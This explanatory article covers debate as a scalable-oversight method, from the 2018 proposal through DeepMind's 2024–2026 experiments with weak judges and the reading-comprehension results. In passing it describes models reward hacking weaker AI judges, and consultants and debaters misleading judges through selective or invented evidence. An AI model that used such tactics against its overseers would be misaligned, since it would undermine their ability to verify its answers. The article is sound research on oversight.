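# Google DeepMind's work on debate before weak judges as a way to truthful answers

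## Why a weaker judge might learn the truth from two stronger debaters

Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Two strong models argue for opposing answers to a question. A weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, reads the arguments and picks an answer, and that decision can then serve as the reward for training the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), all then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. Google DeepMind has since worked on both the theory and the experiments, at first with Irving on its staff.

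The hope is that the correct answer wins even on questions the judge would have gotten wrong alone. This hope is surprising because one might expect a judge who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one to do no better, and perhaps worse, after hearing two clever advocates.

### Supervision when the supervisor cannot tell

Developers shape a language model's behaviour largely through human feedback. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's responses, a second model is trained to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the reward for further training. The method works because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one. For example, anyone can see whether a simulated robot has landed a backflip, though few people could steer it through one.

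Some outputs are hard to judge as well as hard to produce. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a statement of Google DeepMind's safety plans, gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that the contract does what the client wanted, so a single rating would be too expensive to be practical. Raters who cannot check an output will still rate it if asked, and the model then learns to produce whatever earns good ratings. One known result is that reward models score longer responses higher whether or not they are better.

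Replacing the human rater with a model does not remove the difficulty. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model trained with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) learns to exploit systematic errors in the AI judge that rewards it. Researchers call this reward hacking. It gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model, and developers cannot tell when it has begun if they have no independent source of correct answers.

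Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor give accurate feedback to a stronger AI system. In its 2025 document, DeepMind prefers the term "amplified oversight" and aims for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the reasons behind the system's output and had unlimited ability to reflect on them. Nobody is in that position, so DeepMind proposes having the AI system, or a copy of it, reveal those reasons.

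### The debate game

Irving told Quanta Magazine (*Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*) that the idea grew out of Christiano's scheme for breaking hard questions into easier ones that a model could answer honestly. In debate, the models break the question down by arguing. Both see the question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then the judge names a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected this because two models with a shared interest could agree on a consistent set of lies.

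The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who lies should expect to lose to an opponent who exposes the lie. Irving and colleagues went further and hoped that in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone), both debaters tell the truth in the most convincing way they can. They also hoped that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, would get close to such an equilibrium and stay there, and that the resulting debaters would be about as capable as models trained with no safety measures. They wrote that whether the central claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical matter.

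In the 2018 game, the debaters choose their own answers and may both choose the same one, so neither is rewarded just for defending a falsehood. Most experiments instead assign the two sides, so that one debater always has to argue for a wrong answer. They do this for a practical reason. If the side with the right answer beats every liar, then telling the truth is the best strategy, and a debater trained well enough should find it. The debates take place during training, and the trained model can then answer without an opponent or a judge.

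*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One model submits a change to a body of code that is too long for a human expert to review carefully each time during training. A second model, the reviewer, claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function on that input and argues that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, denying that a library function behaves as the coder says. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the documented one, so the judge now only has to look up a version number.

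If the bug is real, the coder must deny something true at some stage, and each denial commits it to a smaller claim, until it is defending a statement that the judge can check in a minute. If the code is sound, the reviewer ends up in that position. Either way, the judge never learns why the rest of the change works, but gets indirect evidence about it, because a capable opponent with a strong incentive to find a flaw searched for the weakest point and chose this one. How reliable that evidence is depends on how well the opponent searched.

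Irving and colleagues made the same point with a tree. The full reason for an answer is the tree of all possible arguments and replies, which is far too big to show anyone, but a debate follows only one branch from root to leaf. They compared this with the board game Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a master's opening move but can count the score when the game ends. The comparison works only if the judge is strict. A debater who loses one point loses the debate, however good the other points were, and so does a debater who abandons an answer halfway through for a better one. Human debates rarely use such rules, and Irving and colleagues expected that judges might find them unintuitive.

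### The 2018 theorem and what it assumes

The proposal came with a result from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources it takes to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, such a judge can settle the problems in the class P. If one powerful model hands it a proposed solution, it can settle NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Adding an opponent gives the question a second layer. The first debater wins on question q if

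∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if there is an argument x that the judge accepts whatever reply y the opponent makes. Each further statement adds a layer. When the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play lets the judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time. Theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

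A debate over how many primes lie below 2^100 shows how a weak judge can learn the truth from stronger debaters. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together fix the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob again picks a wrong part, and after about 100 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge does some subtraction along the way and then tests that number for primality, which is quick. Alice's best strategy is to give the true total at the start, because Bob can win against any other total.

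Bob, however, has to know which half is wrong. On a range of this size, the best method known when the proposal appeared would take about 2^50 steps. The theorem assumes he can do this, because it gives the debaters unlimited computing power. It also assumes a limited judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues stated both assumptions and described the whole argument as an analogy. It suggests that a weak judge does not by itself limit what debate can settle, provided that the debaters are strong enough and play optimally. The theorem doesn't address whether people judge well enough or whether training finds anything near optimal play. OpenAI warned in *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, that nothing guarantees optimal play or correct statements.

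The only experiment in the 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw just a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One always claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, while in the debate the true digit won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

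These gains look larger than they are, because the classifier alone had to choose among ten digits, while in the debate it compared only the two the debaters claimed. The liar did get to try all nine false digits, and scored a win if any of them worked. A second version gives a closer comparison, since the liar did not have to commit to a digit and won whenever the judge picked any wrong one. In that version, debate raised accuracy from 59.4% to 74.4% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 59.7% with four. The debaters were also a search algorithm with full access to the judge, and they could not lie about a pixel, only choose misleading ones.

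The debaters in the experiment saw more than the judge but did not reason better, so knowledge stood in for intelligence. Irving and colleagues made this substitution because existing systems were mostly weaker than humans, and later experiments with text relied on it heavily. It leaves untested the harder case, in which the debaters reason better than the judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early outside assessment, raised the questions of whether the central claim holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

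### True answers and sincere ones

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two properties that are both loosely called honesty in discussions of AI. A system is truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it says what it believes. A model that learned geography from an old atlas and names a former capital is honest but wrong. A model that tries to mislead but has its facts mixed up may tell the truth by accident.

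Evans and colleagues recommended truthfulness rather than honesty as the standard for AI systems, mainly because it is easier to check. An evaluator can compare a statement with the world without settling what it means for a model to believe something. They also saw a loophole in the honesty standard, because a system rewarded for a falsehood could come to believe it and pass as honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) is one attempt to measure honesty directly. It puts a question to a model neutrally to find out what it believes, then applies pressure to see whether it will say otherwise. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty has no operational definition when researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true.

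Debate involves both honesty and truthfulness, and the two are easy to confuse. The mechanism depends on honesty. In the account that Google DeepMind gave in 2025, a debater whose answer is not to the best of its knowledge faces a copy of itself, which can point this out and win. The experiments measure something closer to truthfulness. Their main score is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer, according to the answer key of an existing set of questions. In a debate with assigned sides, one model argues for a wrong answer because its instructions require it, so a high score shows that the judge reached the truth but not what either debater believes. Theory papers add to the confusion by using "honest debater" for the side that argues for the correct answer by the protocol's rules.

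Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. A system that works out what its evaluators would mark as true earns the same reward as one that reports its beliefs, but the two later give different answers to questions the evaluators would get wrong. A debate judge also rewards behaviour, so the result appears to apply to debate, even with a perfect judge. It rules out a guarantee but does not show that such training usually fails.

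### DeepMind's papers from 2023 to 2026

Google DeepMind's researchers first addressed the 2018 framework's assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (November 2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras pointed out that the honest debater in that framework might have to simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many.

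In July 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues published experiments with language models in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Weaker models judged debates between stronger ones on nine sets of questions. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it, and with direct question answering, where the judge works alone. They prompted existing models to debate and trained none of them. Quanta Magazine reported that debate "always led to more accuracy", which is true compared with consultancy but not compared with a judge working alone.

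Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras released prover-estimator debate in June 2025, a protocol meant for arguments whose flaw neither side can find. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun later found and fixed an error in its main theorem, and they are co-authors of the corrected version of July 2026. A month later, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues published a study in which a model learned to solve and criticise mathematics problems while a fixed, weaker judge assigned the rewards. It was the first of these papers to use a judge's verdict for training, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei had intended when they proposed debate eight years earlier.

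## How DeepMind's 2024 experiments were built

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits let the debaters see more than the judge did, and most of the early experiments with text did the same. Researchers showed two debaters a story, hid it from the judge, and let the debaters quote from it. Nearly all of this work used a single set of reading questions, QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues, whose study appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, thought this was too narrow a test. People who supervise very capable AI systems will probably also lag behind them in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, and quotations do little to close such gaps. So the researchers kept the reading questions and added tasks in which the judge and the debaters have the same information and differ only in ability.

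### The nine tasks

Every task consists of questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. The researchers used 128 questions from each task, 1,152 in all, and the study took about 5 million calls to language models. When a benchmark offered more than two options, they kept the correct one and picked a wrong one at random. For some tasks, a wrong answer had to be created.

| Task | Type | Questions | Wrong option |
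|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | extractive | reading comprehension on long texts, mostly science fiction | taken from an earlier study's two-option version |
| BoolQ | extractive | true-or-false questions about Wikipedia articles | the opposite of the right answer |
| GPQA-extractive | extractive | very hard science questions, with an expert's explanation as the text | a random wrong option |
| MMLU | closed | school and college questions on many subjects | a random wrong option |
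| GSM8KQA | closed | grade-school word problems, answered by Python programs | a program that gives the wrong result |
| PrOntoQA | closed | artificial logic puzzles, answered by a chain of reasoning | the correct chain with its statements negated |
| TruthfulQA | closed | questions that invite common misconceptions | a random wrong option |
| GPQA | closed | the same science questions, without the explanation | a random wrong option |
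| MMMU | multimodal | college-level questions that include images | a random wrong option |

In the three extractive tasks, the debaters read a text that the judge can't see. The tasks differ in how much the text matters. A QuALITY text is about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and a judge is unlikely to know the answer without it. BoolQ articles are short and cover facts that a language model may already know. In GPQA-extractive, the hidden text is an expert's explanation of the correct answer, so the debater defending the wrong answer has to argue against that explanation. The same questions also appear in the closed version, so comparing the two shows the effect of giving the debaters a text.

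Debaters put their quotations between special markers, and a simple program checks whether the quoted words appear in the text. Everyone sees each quotation labelled as verified or unverified, and the judge is told not to trust the unverified ones. The program checks only the wording, not the conclusions debaters draw from it. In one BoolQ debate, on whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct, both debaters cited the sentence that says the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct meets another duct. One concluded that the two are different structures, and the other that the cystic duct is a component of the common bile duct and therefore the same thing.

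Kenton and colleagues kept QuALITY despite doubts about it. An earlier study led by Akbir Khan had found that extra rounds of debate did not help the judge on these questions, and that verified quotations alone helped more than quotations combined with arguments. Debate is supposed to reward debaters for pointing out flaws in the opponent's case, but if those findings hold, this task may not. The task also relies on a perfect quotation checker, which people overseeing a superhuman system may not have.

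The closed tasks have no hidden text and therefore no information asymmetry. For GSM8KQA, the researchers had Gemini Pro 1.0 write 32 short programs for each word problem and ran them. A program that produced the benchmark's answer could serve as the correct option, and one that produced a different number could serve as the wrong option, so the wrong option is a mistake that a language model made. The wrong options in PrOntoQA are more artificial. Each puzzle gives a list of premises such as "Fae is a cat" and asks about a conclusion, and the researchers made the wrong option by swapping "is" and "is not" in the correct chain of reasoning. A careful judge could in principle catch the error by checking the chain against the premises.

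MMMU, the one multimodal task, also has no information asymmetry, since the judge sees the images too. Only one of the four judges could process images, so the multimodal results come from one task and one judge.

### The six protocols

A protocol is the procedure by which the judge arrives at an answer. Two of the six protocols are forms of direct question answering and involve no stronger model. In the first, the judge sees only the question and the two answer options. In the second, used only for the extractive tasks, the judge also reads the full text. Comparing the two on those tasks shows how much the judge's accuracy depends on having the text. A scalable oversight method should at least beat the first protocol.

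In consultancy, the researchers assign one of the two answers to a stronger model, the consultant, which argues for it. The judge reads the argument and asks a question, the consultant replies, and after a fixed number of rounds the judge decides. The researchers warn the judge that the consultant may be arguing for either answer, and they tell the consultant that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". They run each question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one.

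One published example uses a TruthfulQA question about when an AI system first beat a professional at the board game Go. The consultant had to defend the answer 1996. The judge asked which program had won and whom it had beaten. The consultant replied that the details might require less accessible archives, then named Handtalk, a program from the 1990s, but did not identify the player. The judge asked why it was avoiding the question, got another vague reply, and chose the other answer, 2016. The judge challenged the consultant's claim as an opponent would in a debate.

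In debate, two copies of the stronger model, called Alice and Bob, argue for opposite answers. They write their first arguments without seeing each other's. Before the second round, each reads the transcript so far and is told to list the biggest flaws in the opponent's case. In the third round, each lists the criticisms it has received and answers them. The judge reads the whole transcript and picks an answer. It asks no questions because Khan's group had found that letting the judge interrupt brought no improvement.

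Only the consultant's prompt includes an instruction to put winning above honesty. The debaters' prompt instructs them to persuade the judge and promises credit for exposing the opponent's misleading claims. The consultant therefore differs from a debater in its instructions as well as in having no opponent. The study did not test these differences separately, so some of the gap between the protocols could come from the prompts' wording.

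Assigning sides differs from real use, where a developer wants the model's own answer and the danger is that this answer is wrong and convincing. The two open protocols address this case. In open consultancy, which Fabien Roger had proposed in *Open consultancy* (2024), a post on the Alignment Forum, the consultant argues for the answer it prefers. In open debate, which Kenton and colleagues added, one debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it prefers and its opponent argues for the other.

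The researchers built open consultancy and open debate from conversations they had already run. They asked the stronger model each question directly, with the text where there was one, and treated its reply as its choice. For open consultancy, they kept the consultancies in which the assigned side matched that choice. For open debate, they labelled as protagonist whichever debater had defended the model's choice.

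This saved a great deal of computing, but it limits what the open versions can test, because the model never picked a side with the judge in mind. Roger proposed training the consultant to choose whichever answer it could argue for most convincingly, in the hope that this would usually be the true one, and taking that choice as the final answer. In the 2024 study the judge still decides, and is still told that the consultant may be on the wrong side. Relabelling the debaters can't change how often the judge is right overall, since the debates are the same, but it lets researchers separate the debates in which the model's own answer was right from those in which it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues did not test a version in which both debaters choose freely and may choose the same answer, which is closer to the game Irving and colleagues described in 2018. They left that for later work.

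### Models and settings

The debaters and consultants in the main experiments were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest model in the study. Four models acted as judge:

- Gemma 7B, a small model that Google released for anyone to download, and the weakest of the four
- GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that Khan's group had also used as a judge
- Gemini Pro 1.0, which performed about as well as GPT-3.5
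- Gemini Pro 1.5 itself

A Gemini Pro 1.5 judge is weaker than the debaters only when it can't see the text. On closed tasks it has the same information and ability as they do, so its results there provide little evidence about scalable oversight. The GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 judges come closest to the situation debate is meant for, in which the judge is weaker than the debaters.

All of these models are old by 2026 standards, and even in 2024 the researchers described them as far from superhuman on many capabilities. The experiments can still show how well a judge does against a better-informed or more capable model, but the gap between GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.5 may be a poor guide to the gap between a person and a much stronger system. Newer debaters could be better at both exposing errors and hiding them.

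Consultancies and debates ran for three rounds, with turns limited to 150 words to keep the judge from favouring whoever wrote more. Consultants and debaters wrote out their reasoning before each argument, but the judge saw only the argument. In the debates, each debater's model wrote four drafts of every turn, and Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the most persuasive. The researchers call this best-of-4 and describe it for debate only. It takes less compute than training and, like rewarding persuasive arguments, favours persuasiveness. The pressure towards persuasiveness is mild here because the debater's own model picks the draft, without the judge.

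By default, the judge read the transcript and answered without reasoning first or seeing worked examples. The researchers tried using one round instead of three, having debaters take turns, having them write only one draft, and letting judges reason first or see six examples. They found that most of these changes made little difference.

Models choosing between two answers often favour one because of its position, so the researchers ran most questions twice with the answers in opposite order, holding a fresh debate each time. To test whether the protocols differed, they compared them on the same questions, which detects smaller differences than comparing separate samples would.

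The sample is still modest. If a judge is right on about 75% of questions, its accuracy on one task of 128 independent questions has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Pooling the five closed tasks gives 640 questions and a margin of about 3.4 points. The paired comparisons are somewhat more precise, but a difference of a few points on a single task means little, and the main results group the tasks by type.

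### Why a trusting judge scores 50% in consultancy

Suppose a judge believes everything the consultant tells it. On each question the consultant argues once for the correct answer and once for the wrong one, so the judge is right the first time and wrong the second. Its accuracy is

½ × 100% + ½ × 0% = 50%,

which is what it would get by flipping a coin. How much the consultant knows makes no difference.

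The same sum works for a judge who is only partly trusting. Let *a* be the chance that the judge sides with a consultant who argues for the correct answer, and *b* the chance that it sides with one who argues for the wrong answer. Then

accuracy = ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*).

The judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between *a* and *b*. If a judge who is right on 75% of questions alone ignores the consultant, *a* is 75% and *b* is 25%, and it still scores 75%. If the consultant is persuasive enough to raise *a* to 95% and *b* to 60%, accuracy falls to 67.5%, which is worse than the judge would do alone. Debate could beat that figure without teaching the judge anything, because two equally persuasive advocates could cancel each other out and leave the judge at 75%.

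Consultancy is a weak comparison, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the consultant's side is assigned at random. Outside the experiment, believing a strong model is often sensible. When Gemini Pro 1.5 answered the closed questions directly, it was right on 84% of them, so a judge who always believed its answer would have scored 84%. With sides assigned at random, a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%.

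Kenton and colleagues chose random assignment to represent a worst case for ordinary human feedback, in which raters can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones and so reward both alike. Roger's *Open consultancy* objects that this makes the baseline too easy for debate to beat. He describes assigned consultancy as roughly a one-round debate with one side removed at random, which should almost always do worse than the debate, and recommends comparing debate with the open form instead. One reply to his post defends the older comparison by arguing that if a deceptive model can argue for a falsehood as convincingly as for the truth, letting it choose its side gives it a chance to mislead on every question, while random assignment leaves the judge no worse off than flipping a coin. Roger answers that anyone who knew they were in that position should flip a coin instead of consulting the model.

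I think Roger has the stronger argument about the choice of baseline. Random assignment is a reasonable way to measure whether a judge can tell good arguments from bad ones. But a developer deciding whether to adopt debate would want to know whether it beats the alternatives, and nobody would choose to consult an adviser who argues for a random answer. The harder comparison is with the judge working alone. Kenton and colleagues say that strong evidence for debate would be a clear win over that judge, or even a match for a judge who has read the text, but they found neither.

 

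That conclusion applies to the study as a whole, but debate did beat the unaided judge when the debaters had a text to quote from.

### What the design leaves out

The researchers did not train the debaters, so their results may not carry over to debate as a training method. The theory behind debate promises accurate judgement only once training has taught the debaters to play the game well, and a prompted model may argue in ways that a trained one would learn to drop. For example, it may ignore the opponent's weakest point because it has never been rewarded for finding one. But training could also make debaters better at misleading a particular judge. Kenton and colleagues argued that it makes sense to check how debate behaves with prompted models before using it for training.

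Weaker language models judged the debates in place of people, which made the experiments cheaper and faster. This could work against debate. Developers tune language models largely on direct questions, and the benchmarks that guide the tuning consist mostly of direct questions too, so a model may be more practised at answering alone than at weighing two opposing cases. The researchers suspected that a little training in judging debates would help, but did not test this. People might do better or worse than these judges, and the researchers call it "a key uncertainty" whether people can follow and accurately judge the arguments of a superhuman system.

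The debaters had already been through training that rewards honesty, among other qualities, so the experiment started with some of the honesty that debate is supposed to produce. A model trained this way may argue half-heartedly for an answer it believes is false, which makes the judge's task easier than it would be against a determined liar. The same is true of a consultant assigned the wrong answer, so the training probably raises scores for both debate and consultancy, and it is hard to say which gains more. Kenton and colleagues suggested repeating the study with "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to be honest or harmless. Other researchers would find that harder to arrange than repeating the original study, which already takes some work because Kenton and colleagues published their prompts and some transcripts but not their code.

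## Results when the judge could not see the source text

Debate has produced its clearest gains on questions about a text that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. Kenton and colleagues found such gains on their extractive tasks in 2024. In the previous two years, other researchers had tested debate on the same collection of stories, QuALITY, and found effects ranging from none to large.

### Why researchers hide the text

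Hiding the source text is a simple way to keep a capable judge from knowing the answer, so anything the judge learns has to come from the debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges estimated the odds before anyone had argued, and in 91% of debates they gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, give two practical reasons for hiding the source text from the judge. A judge with the same information as the debaters can ignore them and answer from its own knowledge, which makes the effect of a debate hard to see. Hiding the text also lets researchers use the best available model as the judge, since even that model lacks information the debaters have. The drawback, as with the handwritten digits, is that the judge often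 reasons as well as the debaters do.

A judge who cannot see the story is easy to fool because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a plot in which that answer is right. The quotation checker is meant to prevent this. It ignores punctuation and capitalization, but treats a quotation as unverified if even one word differs from the story. The judge is also supposed to distrust quotations that the debater forgot to mark.

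Kenton and colleagues adopted the same check but asked the debaters for "passages" instead of "quotes", because models asked for quotes kept picking out dialogue and found nothing to cite in articles without characters. The labels also work only if the judge follows them, and Khan and colleagues noticed that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions.

### Earlier results, from no gain to a large one

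The first two studies found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 experienced writers to argue for one of two answers and to back each argument with up to three short excerpts from the story. They then had 194 online workers judge, who could open the story but had only 90 seconds for about 5,000 words. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that passed both of the researchers' tests for being tempting. On these, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts added, and 71.7% with both the excerpts and the arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had never used the arguments or had given up on them as misleading.

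The two arguments in that study didn't respond to each other, which could explain the failure. So Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to add a rebuttal to each argument. They also used better judges, the top 16 of 32 in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. Judges could abstain when unsure. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and the excerpts alone, 72.8% with the arguments added, and 72.2% with the rebuttals as well. None of these differences was statistically significant.

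These were demanding tests, because the judges in the comparison group already had the story and the best excerpts from it. There was no sign that arguments help a reader who has that evidence. The tests don't show whether a debate helps a judge who has neither the story nor the excerpts.

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story. Their 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be certified quotations. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability after every round, and decided when to stop, with a small score penalty for each extra round. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a difference that was barely significant (p = 0.04). The comparison was also not fully controlled, because the researchers added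 consultancy partway through the project and the group of participants changed over the months.

Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Human judges were right in 78% of debates between copies of GPT-4 and in 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 debaters quoted 127 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for human debaters, and 35% of what GPT-4 quoted repeated earlier quotations. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time. Consultancy therefore did well with GPT-4 partly because the model was bad at deceiving judges, a weakness that a stronger model may not share.

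Khan and colleagues found a clear gain in judges' accuracy with model debaters. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts, and they kept the one that a judge-like model rated most persuasive. Twenty-one people made 953 judgements on 47 questions, and language models also acted as judges.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | Judge with the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
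| Michael and colleagues | people | people | – | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | people | – | 80% | 78% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | people | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (expected) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The 60% for unaided people comes from a separate trial with 24 different questions, so the 28-point gain is approximate. The 89% is the score of people who read the stories when QuALITY's creators tested the questions. Khan and colleagues kept only the questions on which all of those readers agreed, and expected people with the text to score above 89%.

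Better debaters don't fully explain the difference between the two studies. In an early trial, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4 without selecting among drafts, much as Michael and colleagues had done. Human judges were still right in at least 86% of debates, and they did better with debate than with consultancy. Prompts, judges and the choice of questions must explain part of the gap, but it is hard to say which mattered most.

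The human judges also had a fair idea of when they were right. When the researchers kept only the verdicts on ordinary debates in which the judge was at least 75% sure, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those. A developer could use this method to set doubtful cases aside. Model judges were overconfident, so it worked less well for them.

### DeepMind's three extractive tasks

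Kenton and colleagues also found gains from debate when they pooled their three extractive tasks. Three of the four judges (GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5) were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy or when they answered alone. The fourth, Gemma 7B, did no better after a debate than alone. Every judge was most accurate when it read the text itself. The researchers concluded that even a weak model uses information best when it has direct access to it, and that some information is lost when it is passed through a debate.

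The science task is probably a weaker test than the stories. The debater on the right side can quote the expert's explanation to the judge, which nearly gives away the answer, and the other debater may give up. Khan and colleagues saw this on other question sets and warned that it inflates the scores. If the wrong side always concedes, the judge is right 100% of the time, and the score doesn't show whether debate works. They preferred QuALITY partly because a long story offers enough material to make a wrong answer look plausible.

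Gemma 7B's result suggests that there is a limit to how weak the judge can be. A judge has to follow two conflicting cases and notice which quotations matter, and a small model may not manage it. The study by Khan and colleagues supports this, since its weaker judges, such as GPT-3.5, became less accurate when a debate ran past two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy held steady. Debate is meant to work with a judge who knows less than the debaters, but that judge must still be able to tell a good reply from a bad one.

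The judge with the text sets a ceiling on what debate could achieve here, and Khan and colleagues express their results as the share of the distance to it that a protocol covers:

(accuracy with the protocol − accuracy alone) ÷ (accuracy with the text − accuracy alone).

For the model judge in the table, debate closes about 62% of the gap between 48% and the 92.5% ceiling, or (75.6 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48), and the researchers report about 60% on a larger set of 400 questions. Consultancy closes about 13% by the same calculation. As the judge model got better, the share grew for debate and shrank for consultancy. Human judges came much closer to the ceiling than model judges did. Falling short of the ceiling is not a serious objection to debate, which is meant for cases where the supervisor can't read everything. But when the text is short enough to give to the judge, these results favor doing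 so.

### Quotations did more than arguments

Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo for both the debaters and the judge, and found that the judge was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, because the wrong side could use prose to mislead. The judge did worst when the debaters could only argue. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read and because real systems produce prose.

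Other evidence also points to the importance of quotations. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause, found in 67% of cases, was that the debater arguing for the correct answer had chosen poor quotations, often leaving out a decisive one from the story. In the first study by Parrish and colleagues, the excerpts helped but the arguments did not.

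A lone consultant arguing for the wrong answer leaves out the key evidence against it, which an opponent would supply without being asked. Michael and colleagues found that judges were less often right with human consultants than with human debaters, even though the consultants quoted more new text per round (402 characters against 362) and revealed more of the story overall (5.8% against 3.5%). In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues put the same figure at 74%.

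On these tasks, debate works largely as a way of searching a document. Two debaters with opposite interests each pick out the lines that help them, and the judge compares the lines. This resembles the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, in which the debaters could choose misleading pixels but not lie about them. The mechanism is more modest than the one Irving and colleagues proposed, which depends on each side exposing the other's false claims.

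It is unclear how much the debates exposed false claims. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one, which left debaters no chance to reply, and saw no significant loss of accuracy. Human judges may rely more on replies. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 25% of the mistaken verdicts in debates came from judges who stopped after the first round, before either side could answer the other.

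### What a hidden text stands for

The closest real case is a supervisor who doesn't have time to read all of a long text, such as the contract of several thousand pages in DeepMind's example, a large body of code, or a year of company email. In such cases an ordinary search function is a perfect quotation checker. The supervisor would also be better off than the judges in these experiments, because a supervisor who doubts a quotation can read the text around it.

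The stories in these experiments are about 7,000 tokens long, short enough for a model to read whole, yet the debater arguing for the correct answer often missed the best quotation. In a document a thousand times longer, the decisive clause would be harder to find, and an honest debater who missed it would lose despite being right. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to questions that need much more evidence.

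Some claims also cannot be proved by a quotation. One question in the second study by Parrish and colleagues asks about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer is that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The writer arguing for the wrong answer quoted real lines in which the ship mentions its "masters" and suggested that these were probably bounty hunters. A checker would pass all of these lines. The rebuttal is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which no quotation can show. An opponent helps a little, because a debater who found the words "bounty hunters" in the story would certainly quote them, so the judge can infer something from their absence. That inference is less reliable if the debater searched poorly.

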